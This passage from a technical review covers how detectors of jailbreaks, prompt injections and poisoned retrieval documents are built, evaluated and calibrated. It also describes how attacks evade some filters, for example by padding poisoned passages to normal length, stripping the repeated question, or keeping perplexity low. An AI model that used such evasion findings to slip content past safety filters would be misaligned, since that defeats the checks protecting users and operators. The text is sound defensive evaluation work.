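Here $H$ is the entropy of the errors after the softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1. The entropy equals $\log m$ when the shares are equal and is near zero when one layer has almost the whole share. With four layers, errors of 3, 3, 3 and 3 give $R=0$, while errors of 0, 0, 0 and 12, which have the same average, give about 1.52. Errors of 100 at every layer would also give zero, so this score would not detect an attack that disturbed all the layers equally, however large the disturbance.

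No later layer is available for reconstructing the network's last step, from the final activations to the answer, so the detector slightly transforms the image and measures how much the answer changes relative to the activations. Training on clean images selects transformations that leave the answers to clean images mostly unchanged, so a large change is suspicious.

The detector then rescales both scores so that each has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 on clean data, and adds their squares. Scores of 2 and 1 give a total of 5, and scores of −3 and 0 give 9. Because squaring removes the sign, the detector also flags an image whose layers fit together unusually well.

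On a standard set of small photographs, the combined score had an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00 for three common attacks, compared with 0.52 to 0.62 for the method of Papernot and McDaniel. The gap was smaller on larger photographs, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 for the combined score and 0.69 to 0.89 for the older method. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

Yun and colleagues also examined why the detector might be hard to evade. For 1,000 successful attacks, they compared the change to the image that would best fool the classifier with the change that would best lower the reconstruction score. The median cosine between the two directions was −0.76, so a step that helps with one aim usually hurts the other. This conflict makes evasion harder, but it didn't stop the full-knowledge attack described in the previous section. The experiments also used only image classifiers,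 so they don't show whether an attack in words causes similar jumps in a language model.

### Sensitivity to masked words

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, apply a related idea to text. They hypothesise that an attack that only just changes a classifier's answer leaves the text in an unstable position, where another small change moves its embedding a long way.

To measure this, they hide one word at a time behind a mask symbol and compute the embedding again. If $e(T)$ is the embedding of text $T$ and $\tilde e_k$ its embedding with word $k$ masked, the sensitivity to that word is

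$$s_k=1-\cos\big(e(T),\tilde e_k\big).$$

For example, if masking a word moves the embedding from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the sensitivity is 0.04. Tuck and Verma compute the sensitivity for the 20 words that most influence the classifier's answer, which they find from its gradients. A small neural network then takes each word's sensitivity and influence, in the order of the words, and classifies the text as an attack or not.

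The experiments used three datasets (news articles, film reviews and business reviews), two language models and three attacks. Average sensitivity was about 0.028 in attacked texts and 0.014 in clean ones. The overall ratio of attacked to clean was 1.89, and it was almost the same, 1.88, when Tuck and Verma masked random words, so the instability affects the whole text and not just the words the attacker changed. Masking influential words still helped the final detector. On news articles with one of the models, its accuracy against BERT-Attack was 84.5% with influential words and 71.7% with random ones.

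Tuck and Verma summarise the results as over 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But their best version was less than 85% accurate in 5 of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, with a minimum of 75.5%. All five involved BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words that fit the context, while the other attacks change words or characters in simpler ways. When the detector was trained on character changes and then tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

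This drop matters because the detector must be trained on labelled examples of attacks and clean texts, 5,000 for each combination, half of them clean. It also needs access to the classifier's gradients. An operator without attack examples could use the average sensitivity as a score and calibrate it on clean texts, but a ratio of averages doesn't show how many attacks would exceed the threshold. If some clean texts are three times as sensitive as the average, a threshold high enough to let them through will also let through many attacks. The theory applies to texts that have just crossed a classifier's boundary. The altered supplier list hasn't crossed one, and there is no obvious reason for it to be more sensitive than the original.

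### The path of a jailbreak prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. It often adds text to a harmful request to get the model to comply. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that such a prompt should look harmful at some of the model's layers and harmless at others. Their detector follows the prompt from layer to layer.

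The detector stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance to the new prompt, finds the ten closest harmless ones, and averages their positions in the sorted list. If the ten closest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 40 harmful prompts come first and ten harmless ones follow, it is 45.5. The averages from all the layers form the prompt's trajectory. Because the trajectory depends only on ranks, it isn't affected by the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and models.

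An isolation forest trained only on harmless trajectories then scores the trajectory. This standard anomaly detector repeatedly splits the data at random values and classes a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. In one example, jailbreak prompts were closer to the harmful references in the middle layers and moved towards the harmless ones in the later layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak on four language models. Their method's average AUROC on each model was between 0.92 and 0.95, and it was the best of eight methods in 31 of the 40 combinations of jailbreak and model. They also tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. With a false-positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts, their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 2% of these harmless prompts. A competing detector, which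 uses another language model to classify prompts, caught 99% of jailbreaks but flagged 55% of the harmless prompts.

The comparison on alarming words somewhat favours the detector, because a quarter of its harmless references were prompts of this kind from the same collection as the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues also added such prompts to the competitors' training data, which cut one competitor's false positive rate from 55% to 26%, still far above the detector's 2%. The harmful references overlap with the test data too, because one of their three collections supplied the requests from which the jailbreaks were built. This probably matters less, because references from another collection gave AUROCs in a similar range.

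Zhang and colleagues also found that earlier detectors based on a model's internal signals missed most attacks designed to evade them, while their own detector still caught most.

The detector falls between clean-data detection and learning from attacks. It needs no jailbreak examples, and only harmless prompts determine what counts as a normal trajectory. However, the ranks depend on the harmful references, so someone has to decide in advance what harmful requests look like. The detector responds to a prompt that comes close to such requests at some layers, but not to a request to summarise a supplier list or to the list itself.

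### Drift from a clean counterpart

If a clean version of a text is available, a detector can compare the two directly. This is the basis of Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection, or ZEDD, by Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). "Drift" here means the difference between two versions of one text, not a change over time in a stream of prompts, which operators can also monitor. If $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the suspect text and $x'$ its clean counterpart, then

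$$\text{drift}(x,x')=1-\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

This is the same formula as in word masking, but the second text is a clean version of the first. The score detects a prompt injection if the injection changes the embedding more than the differences between two clean versions usually do.

ZEDD doesn't set its threshold by ranking clean scores. It fits two normal curves to the drift scores of a whole batch, without using the labels, and assumes that the lower curve belongs to clean pairs and the higher one to attacks. The basic threshold $\tau$ is the point where the two curves cross, after weighting each by its share of the batch:

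$$w_{\text{clean}}\,g_{\text{clean}}(\tau)=w_{\text{attack}}\,g_{\text{attack}}(\tau).$$

A search then adjusts this threshold so that the detector flags about 50% of all pairs and, according to the fitted clean curve, at most 3% of clean pairs exceed it.

Sekar and colleagues tested ZEDD on 51,603 pairs of texts. In 25,801 pairs both texts were clean, and the other 25,802 each contained an attack and its clean counterpart. The attacks came from a public competition in which participants wrote emails to manipulate an AI email assistant. The table gives the results for four encoders. The last column is calculated from the reported recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

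| Encoder | Attacks caught | False-positive rate as printed | False-positive rate implied by recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The two columns of false-positive rates should agree but don't. The printed accuracies match the implied rates, so the printed rates may come from a different run. The Sentence-BERT results are also inconsistent. Sekar and colleagues sort the attacks into five categories and report that this encoder caught between 86.2% and 95.9% in each, but they give an overall rate of 81.78%, which can't be the average of five higher numbers. Llama 3 exceeds the 3% limit whichever false-positive rate is used. This can happen because the limit applies to a fitted curve, which may not match the real scores, and it lacks the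 conformal rule's guarantee.

The errors in the table are modest, and ZEDD clearly separates most of these pairs. But it might not work for the company's assistant, because ZEDD had several things in the test that the assistant would not have.

The most important input to the drift score is a clean counterpart of each email. Sekar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3.5, rewrite each attack email without its malicious content. When a new email arrives at the assistant, nobody has a clean version of it. The company could have a model write one, but the model would have to identify the malicious content in order to remove it, which is most of the detection task. If the rewrite leaves the malicious instructions in place, the two texts will be nearly the same and the drift will be small. In one published example, according to the caption, a jailbreak email was cleaned by removing triple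 exclamation marks.

Some documents have a natural counterpart, such as the previous version of the same file. In the supplier list, however, the attack changes one number, while a legitimate update might change several and could easily have the larger drift.

ZEDD also learns from attacks. Sekar and colleagues trained each encoder, using pairs labelled as clean or attacked, to place attacks far from their counterparts. They use the "zero-shot" in ZEDD's name to describe the method after this training. The training and test pairs came from the same competition and went through the same rewriting process, so the results don't show how well ZEDD detects other kinds of attack.

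Another problem with the threshold is that its target of flagging half the pairs matches the test, where half the pairs contained attacks, but real documents are mostly clean. Suppose that drift scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 for clean pairs, a mean of 0.5 for attacks, and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. With equal numbers of each, the curves cross at 0.3, and a detector with this threshold misses 2.3% of attacks. If only 20 of 10,000 pairs are attacks, as in the week of documents in the previous section, the curves cross at about 0.455, and a detector with that threshold misses about 33%.

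The 50% target would lower the threshold again until it met the 3% limit. The detector would then flag about 299 clean pairs along with at most 20 attacks. This assumes the method finds the right curves, but with only 20 attacks in 10,000 pairs, the second curve may well fit a group of unusual clean texts instead of the attacks.

Sekar and colleagues also raised the limit on false positives from 3% to 10%. With Sentence-BERT, the share of clean pairs flagged rose from 1.7% to 8.1%, but the detection rate in each attack category rose by at most 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the attacks that the detector missed must therefore have had drift scores well inside the clean range. Catching them would require a different score, because no reasonable threshold on this one would work.

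### Perplexity

Perplexity needs neither embeddings nor a clean counterpart. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, which reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the standard formula for a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$:

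$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The text's perplexity is about 2.8. If a string of random characters replaces the last token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 20. An operator can calibrate a perplexity threshold on clean texts, as with any other score.

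Perplexity filters became popular because some automated attacks on language models produce garbled text. These attacks search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a request, without selecting for readability. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity filters against such attacks on several language models, using both a filter that scores the whole prompt and one that divides it into short windows and checks each one.

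The windows help because an average over a long text can hide a short garbled string. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 each have a probability of 0.25 and ten garbled ones each have a probability of 0.0001. Its overall perplexity is 4.3, barely more than the 4.0 of a document without the string. A window containing only the garbled tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

An attacker can also optimise for low perplexity. In the 2023 experiments, these attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed version. Lowering the perplexity further made the attacks ineffective. The filter therefore hinders attacks that depend on strange strings, but the study still calls filtering by perplexity alone "heavy-handed".

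Perplexity responds more to form than to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example with GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" keeps the meaning but raises it to 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 500 would therefore flag the misspelled sentence but not the one with the opposite meaning.

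Google's 2025 report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* likewise found, in a test on its own models, that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but not against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false positives on computer code, web addresses and mathematics, which have naturally high perplexity. In the company's collection, the printer manual might raise more alarms than a well-written injection. However, the filter needs little extra computation, because a language model can calculate the probabilities while processing the text.

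Poisoned documents can be fluent, since the attacker can have a language model write them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a study of attacks on document collections, found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of its poisoned texts also flagged a large fraction of the clean ones. However, the paper reports computing perplexity with a tool that only splits text into tokens and doesn't assign probabilities, which weakens this evidence. *Someone Hid It* (2026) found a similar overlap. Its altered documents had higher perplexity than the originals but stayed within the natural range of a collection of about 50,000 documents.

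The supplier list with the false account number also passes a perplexity filter. A language model without access to the real number can't predict its digits, so it assigns about the same probability to both numbers.

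## Why a good ranking can still give bad decisions

A detector can rank almost every attack above almost every clean input and still flag none of the attacks, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the miss rate depends on how many attacks score above the threshold. The table gives invented scores for 100 clean documents and 100 attacks, and the detector flags any input that scores above 6. Every score then falls by 3, perhaps because the operator has changed the encoder.

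| Score | Clean, before | Attacks, before | Clean, after | Attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

After the change, the false-positive rate falls from 2% to 0% and the miss rate rises from 10% to 100%, but the AUROC stays at 0.986, counting ties as half. Lowering the threshold to 3 would restore the original rates, but an operator without attack examples may notice only that the false alarms have stopped.

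A high AUROC can also mislead when no scores have moved. It equals the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, and most of these are too high for any operator to accept. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared trained detectors of prompt injections on about 24,000 inputs in *PromptShield*. Meta's PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.874 and InjecGuard had 0.765. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, PromptGuard caught 12.8% of the attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%, so an operator who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse detector for that rate. Meta had reported a detection rate of 71% at the same false-positive rate on its own test data, which suggests that the choice of test data matters at least as much as the metric.

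### Ten filters on the same documents

The October 2026 preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, by Pushkal Kumar and Arvin Sahaym, deals with both the metric and the test data. It studies filters that remove poisoned documents after the assistant retrieves them and before the language model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym tested each filter on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each: general knowledge, medical abstracts, financial reports and contracts. They used 40 questions per collection, with ten retrieved documents per question.

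The attacks came from four families. One supports a false answer with five passages per question, and another presents a false answer as a correction in a single passage. The third injects instructions, and the fourth tries to stop the assistant from answering.

Seven of the ten filters are existing methods, and the other three use the same learned scorer with different thresholds. The existing methods include the perplexity threshold from the previous section. TrustRAG and RAGDefender remove groups of retrieved documents that are suspiciously similar to each other. The contradiction filter keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. DRS, short for directional relative shift, scores how far an embedding has moved along the directions in which clean embeddings vary least.

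*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another existing method, RAGuard, which splits each document into two parts and computes the log perplexity of each. Its thresholds are empirical quantiles of a reference sample. RAGuard flags a document if the difference between the two log perplexities is in the highest or lowest 2.5%, if the larger of the two is in the highest 2.5%, or if the document's similarity to the question is in the highest 2.5%. Together, the tests should flag at most 5% + 2.5% + 2.5% = 10% of clean documents.

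Cheng and colleagues draw the reference sample at random from the whole collection, but the assistant retrieves the documents most similar to the question, so the two groups aren't exchangeable. One of their collections has about 2.7 million texts, and the top 2.5% for any question contains about 67,000 of them. Applied as described, the similarity test would flag every document the assistant retrieved, so their experiments presumably used some other sample. Kumar and Sahaym avoided the problem by setting the thresholds on clean documents retrieved for other questions.

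The next table shows how six of the existing filters perform against the attack with five passages per question. The rates are averages over the four collections, and the miss rates are calculated from the published results for each one.

| Filter | Intended false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.3% | 65% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |
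| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 80% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | none stated | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| RAGDefender | none stated | 5.7% | 12% |
| Contradiction filter | none stated | 42.0% | 92% |

The contradiction filter did worse than random removal, since it removed 42% of the clean documents and only 8% of the poisoned ones, possibly because five poisoned passages that agree with each other can easily form the largest consistent set.

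TrustRAG missed almost no poisoned documents, but on the financial reports it removed 66.5% of the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym describe a miss rate of zero with a false-positive rate above one half as "a closed door, not a detector". They also ran TrustRAG's released code on sets of five retrieved documents. For 86 of 100 questions, all five were poisoned, and for 84 questions TrustRAG returned no documents. It had detected the attack, but the employee who asked the question would have had no documents to answer it from.

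DRS's threshold was the 99th percentile of the clean calibration scores, but its false-positive rate was ten times the intended 1%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because with 500 independent calibration scores the true rate would have a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. A more likely explanation is that the calibration and test documents weren't exchangeable. Kumar and Sahaym followed the method's published algorithm and calibrated DRS on the 50 closest clean documents for each of 20 questions, but they tested it on only the ten closest for other questions. Documents retrieved for the same question also tend to be alike, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 independent ones.

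This problem was worse in an earlier draft of the preprint. Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS on 199 clean documents, too few for embeddings with 384 coordinates, and the filter removed 94.5% of the clean medical documents, compared with 3.5% after the correction. The draft also reported a near-zero miss rate for DRS, because the filter blocked almost everything.

### Clues in the benchmarks

The miss rates in the table are probably too low, because the poisoned passages contained clues unrelated to their harm. One clue was the target question, which PoisonedRAG, the most-cited attack, copies into every poisoned passage. A filter can find these passages by searching each document for the question. On the general-knowledge collection, this search missed none of the poisoned passages and flagged 2.5% of clean documents, while RAGuard missed 19.1% of the poisoned passages and flagged 6.5% of clean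 documents.

The poisoned passages also differed in length. The typical one in the medical collection had 42 words, far fewer than the abstracts around it, and a detector that used only the word count had an AUROC of 1.000. Length doesn't determine whether a dosage is false, so a filter that relies on it may score perfectly on this benchmark without being able to recognise harmful content.

Kumar and Sahaym propose checking a benchmark for these clues before running any filter on it. They measure the share of poisoned documents that contain the target question and the share whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents. On the medical benchmark, these shares were 100% and 0%, the most revealing values possible.

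Similar clues were common in a survey of 21 published evaluations. Eight used poison that contained the question, five used poison identifiable by its length or repeated fragments, two used poison without the question, and six gave too little information to tell. In one of the five, every clean text had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999.

Only one of the 21 reported any ranking metric, and 12 left out the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. That omission is therefore a bigger problem in this field than a misleading AUROC. Some newer work gives both error rates. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that its filter removed on average at least 95% of the poisoned documents under each of two attacks, and at most 10% of the clean ones. With ten clean documents per question, a 10% rate would mean losing an average of one per question.

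Kumar and Sahaym removed only the repeated question from the PoisonedRAG passages and tested them again to see how much it had helped RAGuard. The assistant still retrieved 93% of the passages, but RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. Some loss was expected because one of RAGuard's tests measures similarity to the question, but the size of the loss means that most of RAGuard's success on the benchmark depended on the repetition.

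TrustRAG and RAGDefender were less affected. Their released code still removed 98% and 83% of the poisoned passages, respectively, when given all five for a question along with five clean ones. But having five similar passages per question is also a feature of this attack, and an attacker who plants a single document doesn't produce them.

The importance of each clue varied between collections. Without the repeated question, the learned scorer's miss rate rose by 42 percentage points on the financial reports but by one on the medical abstracts. When the poisoned passages were about as long as the clean documents, the miss rate rose by 98 points on the medical abstracts and by one on the financial reports. Researchers who removed only one clue could easily conclude that the filter had learned to recognise harmful content, when it was using the other clue.

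The claim that the two measures predict which benchmarks are too easy rests on only four collections. For individual combinations of collection, attack and filter, the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases, which is not much better than chance. Kumar and Sahaym also generated the poison themselves for 15 of the 16 combinations of collection and attack. For the other, PoisonedRAG on the general-knowledge collection, they used the passages released by its creators. This makes the RAGuard result stronger evidence than most of the others, although they re-implemented the filter and tested it on only 40 questions.

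### Calibration collapse and signal collapse

RAGuard's ranking and decisions both failed when the repeated question was removed. The learned scorer is a neural network that estimates the probability that a document is poisoned, using features such as its length and its overlap with the question. It made no errors on the original medical benchmark. When the poison's length changed, the scorer's ranking remained mostly intact, but its decisions failed almost completely.

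Kumar and Sahaym then padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with meaningless filler. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the miss rate at the deployed threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%, and the share of planted passages that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%. On the same scores, a threshold chosen to give a 5% false-positive rate would have missed only 32.1% of the attacks. About two thirds of the attacks therefore still scored above 95% of the clean documents, even though nearly all the attacks now scored below the deployed threshold.

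The scorer had learned from labelled examples that short documents were poisoned, so it treated a normal length as evidence that a document was clean. A version without the length feature missed only 2.6% of the same attacks and had a higher AUROC. A model built from decision trees, using the same features as the original scorer, missed none. The failure was therefore specific to this scorer and may not occur in other filters.

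Kumar and Sahaym call this failure calibration collapse. The ranking is still usable, but the deployed threshold no longer separates attacks from clean inputs. Changing the threshold can partly repair this, though with some false positives. It can't repair a signal collapse, in which the ranking itself is no better than chance.

The word "calibration" has a different meaning here from the one in the rest of this reference. It refers to whether a score of 0.8 really means an 80% chance of an attack. The scorer's threshold depended on this, because it came from costs and not from clean scores. Suppose a missed attack costs $\rho$ times as much as a false alarm. Flagging an input with attack probability $p$ is worthwhile if the expected cost of missing it, $\rho p$, is at least the expected cost of a false alarm, $1-p$. This gives

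$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. This rule gives the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are correct. But the scorer learned its probabilities from sets in which 34% of the documents were poisoned, and the share in the tests ranged from 9% to 75%.

A threshold set from clean scores doesn't need correct probabilities. The scorer flagged none of the clean medical documents, so a clean-data threshold that allowed a few false positives would have been lower and caught some of the attacks that scored just below the old one. Kumar and Sahaym tried such a threshold on a harder version of the length experiment, in which the filler was ordinary prose and the AUROC was 0.880. The miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the false-positive rate rose by 1.47 percentage points. Clean-data calibration therefore helps against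 calibration collapse, but most attacks still got through.

When the poisoned medical passages contained neither clue, the scorer's AUROC was 0.503, and the same repair changed the miss rate by less than three percentage points. This signal collapse is less alarming than it looks because the assistant retrieved only 18% of the altered passages. A stronger attack on the general-knowledge collection lowered the AUROC to 0.518 and raised the miss rate to 94.8%, and the assistant still retrieved 86% of the altered passages.

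RAGuard's result without the repeated question is closer to a signal collapse, even though its AUROC was well above chance. Its thresholds were already quantiles of the clean scores, and adjusting them to a 5% false-positive rate would still have missed 79.6% of attacks. An operator who has only clean scores can't detect either failure or tell which one has happened, because both concern the scores of attacks.

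Some benchmarks can't reveal a bad threshold. The clues often pushed the learned scorer's outputs so close to 0 or 1 that almost any threshold gave the same result. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection, attack and clue, the scorer's three thresholds led to identical decisions on every document. Two of the thresholds were equal by definition in two of those 12 combinations, but in the other ten, no document in the benchmark scored between the thresholds.

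### When attacks are rare

About a third of the documents in the learned scorer's training sets were poisoned, but attacks on a real system are usually much rarer. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of clean inputs. It raises 10,094 alarms, 95 for attacks and 9,999 for clean inputs. Only 0.94% of the alarms are real, so a reviewer has to read about 106 alarms to find one attack.

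In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

For at least half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, $f$ would have to be at most 95/999,900, or about 0.0095%. Under the conformal rule, a threshold this strict requires at least 10,525 clean calibration scores. A stricter threshold also usually catches fewer attacks. Jacob and colleagues' best detector, which had an AUROC of 0.998, caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, almost the same as in this example. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it caught only 47.5%. On the same million inputs, the stricter setting would give about 500 false alarms and 48 real ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would still be false.

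Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, reports far more false positives than its researchers had expected. They later attributed this to the rarity of real attacks. They still advised accepting more false alarms and having analysts sort through them, because a stricter detector might miss a real attack.

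That advice suits a detector that sends alerts to a security team. When a filter silently removes documents, no analyst is there to correct its mistakes, and its false positives appear as worse answers. The acceptable false-positive rate therefore depends on what happens to a flagged input as well as on how common attacks are.

### What a detection result should report

The most important figures are the false-positive rate and the miss rate at the threshold the operator will use, reported alongside the AUROC. Detectors should be compared at the same false-positive rate. The report should also state how many clean examples were used to set the threshold, where they came from, and what share of real inputs the operator expects to be attacks. The threshold should be set on data outside the test set. Jacob and colleagues chose theirs on the test data and write that they should have used separate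 validation data.

A reader also needs to know how the researchers made the attacks. Kumar and Sahaym ask for the share of poisoned documents that contain the target question and for the lengths of poisoned and clean documents, measured on the complete passage the attacker inserts. They recommend removing one clue at a time, retesting, and reporting the results even when nothing changes. They also ask for the number of distinct scores the detector produced, because a detector with only two possible scores offers almost no choice of threshold.

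When the report claims that an altered attack evades a filter, it should show that the attack still works. An altered passage does not count as a successful evasion if the assistant no longer retrieves it or if it no longer contains the false answer.

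## Keeping a threshold valid over time and repeated attempts

An operator usually measures a detector's error rates once, before deployment, and then relies on them for months. In that time the company's documents may change, an engineer may update the encoder, attacks may get into the calibration set, and an attacker can keep trying until an input gets past the detector.

### Clean documents change

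Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, so new clean inputs must resemble the calibration inputs. Suppose the company opens an office whose documents make up 20% of the total. If the detector flags 5% of the old kind of document and 30% of the new kind, its overall false-positive rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

A modest change in all the scores can also raise the false-alarm rate. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, used simulated clean scores to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. When they rescaled new clean scores by 25%, the rate doubled to about 10%.

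The increase can't exceed the total variation distance between the old and new clean scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scores. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for network traffic classifiers. The bound has limited practical use here because estimating the distance takes a sample of new clean scores, which an operator could use to recalibrate instead.

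If the documents fall into known groups, the operator can also calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. With one threshold for contracts and another for everything else, a rise in the number of contracts does not change either group's false-positive rate. Each group needs at least 19 clean scores of its own for a rate of 5%.

Another method keeps the old calibration scores but gives more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. Let $w(x)$ be the frequency of inputs like $x$ now, divided by their frequency at calibration. For a new input $x^*$ with score $s$, the weighted p-value is

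$$p_w=\frac{w(x^*)+\sum_{i:\,S_i\ge s}w(x_i)}{w(x^*)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose contracts were 40 of the 199 calibration documents and their share has since doubled from about 20% to 40%. Contracts then have a weight of 2 and other documents a weight of 0.75. Nine calibration documents, six of them contracts, score at least as high as a new contract. The new contract's ordinary p-value is 10/200, or 5%, so the detector would flag it. Its weighted p-value is 16.25/201.25, or about 8%, so with weighting it would pass.

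In Araz and Spannowsky's simulation, this correction brought the false-alarm rate back to about 4.5%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the change themselves, but an operator has to estimate them. The usual estimate comes from a simple classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, and Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that it often fails on embeddings. With a few hundred texts and up to 4,096 coordinates, the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, so it scored every old text as unlike the new ones. For three of the four safety models tested, every calibration text then received the same minimum weight, so the correction had no effect.

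Reducing the embeddings to 32 coordinates beforehand helped when the calibration texts were all harmless and the new texts were all harmful. Leong measured how often the method's set of possible labels contained the true one, with a target of 90%. With the reduction, this rate rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Because none of the new texts were harmless, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms when harmless traffic changes.

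Before recalibrating, an operator has to notice that something has changed. Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values $x$, between the shares of the two samples that lie at or below $x$:

$$D=\sup_x\big|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(x)-\hat F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|.$$

In 86.8% of 800 simulated streams, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 inputs on average to detect the change. These changes were large, since mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones. A more realistic mixture of harmless text, including code, creative writing and long conversations, raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4% for the one model tested. The monitor therefore needs calibration data as varied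 as the real traffic, as the detector does.

### The encoder changes

An encoder update can change the score of every text, even if the texts stay the same. The old threshold was calibrated with the previous scoring function, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies to the new scores.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates for a toxic-comment classifier. They took 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic, computed embeddings with two language models, and trained a simple linear classifier on 70% of the data. Without retraining the classifier, they then altered the test embeddings by adding random noise to each coordinate, moving all the embeddings in the same direction, or rotating them.

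The classifier's AUROC began between 0.85 and 0.90. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 lowered it by less than 5%, but noise of about 0.02 lowered it to 0.50, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

The experiment doesn't show that a small encoder update has this effect. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°, but they add it to each of the 896 coordinates of a unit vector. The noise therefore has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which turns the vector by about 31°. Random noise also destroys information, whereas a real update may rearrange it in a way a retrained classifier can use.

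Sahoo and colleagues also report an AUROC near 0.5 when all embeddings move in a single direction, which is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, so it can ruin the threshold but not the ranking that AUROC measures. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 should make little difference. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that nobody knows how large the changes typically are.

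Repairing a clean-data detector is simpler than repairing a trained classifier because it needs no new labels. The operator computes new embeddings for the old clean texts, refits the detector on one part of them and sets a new threshold on the rest. This requires keeping the texts, not just their scores. The new threshold restores the false-positive guarantee, but the operator has to score a collection of attacks again to learn the new miss rate.

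### Attacks in the calibration set

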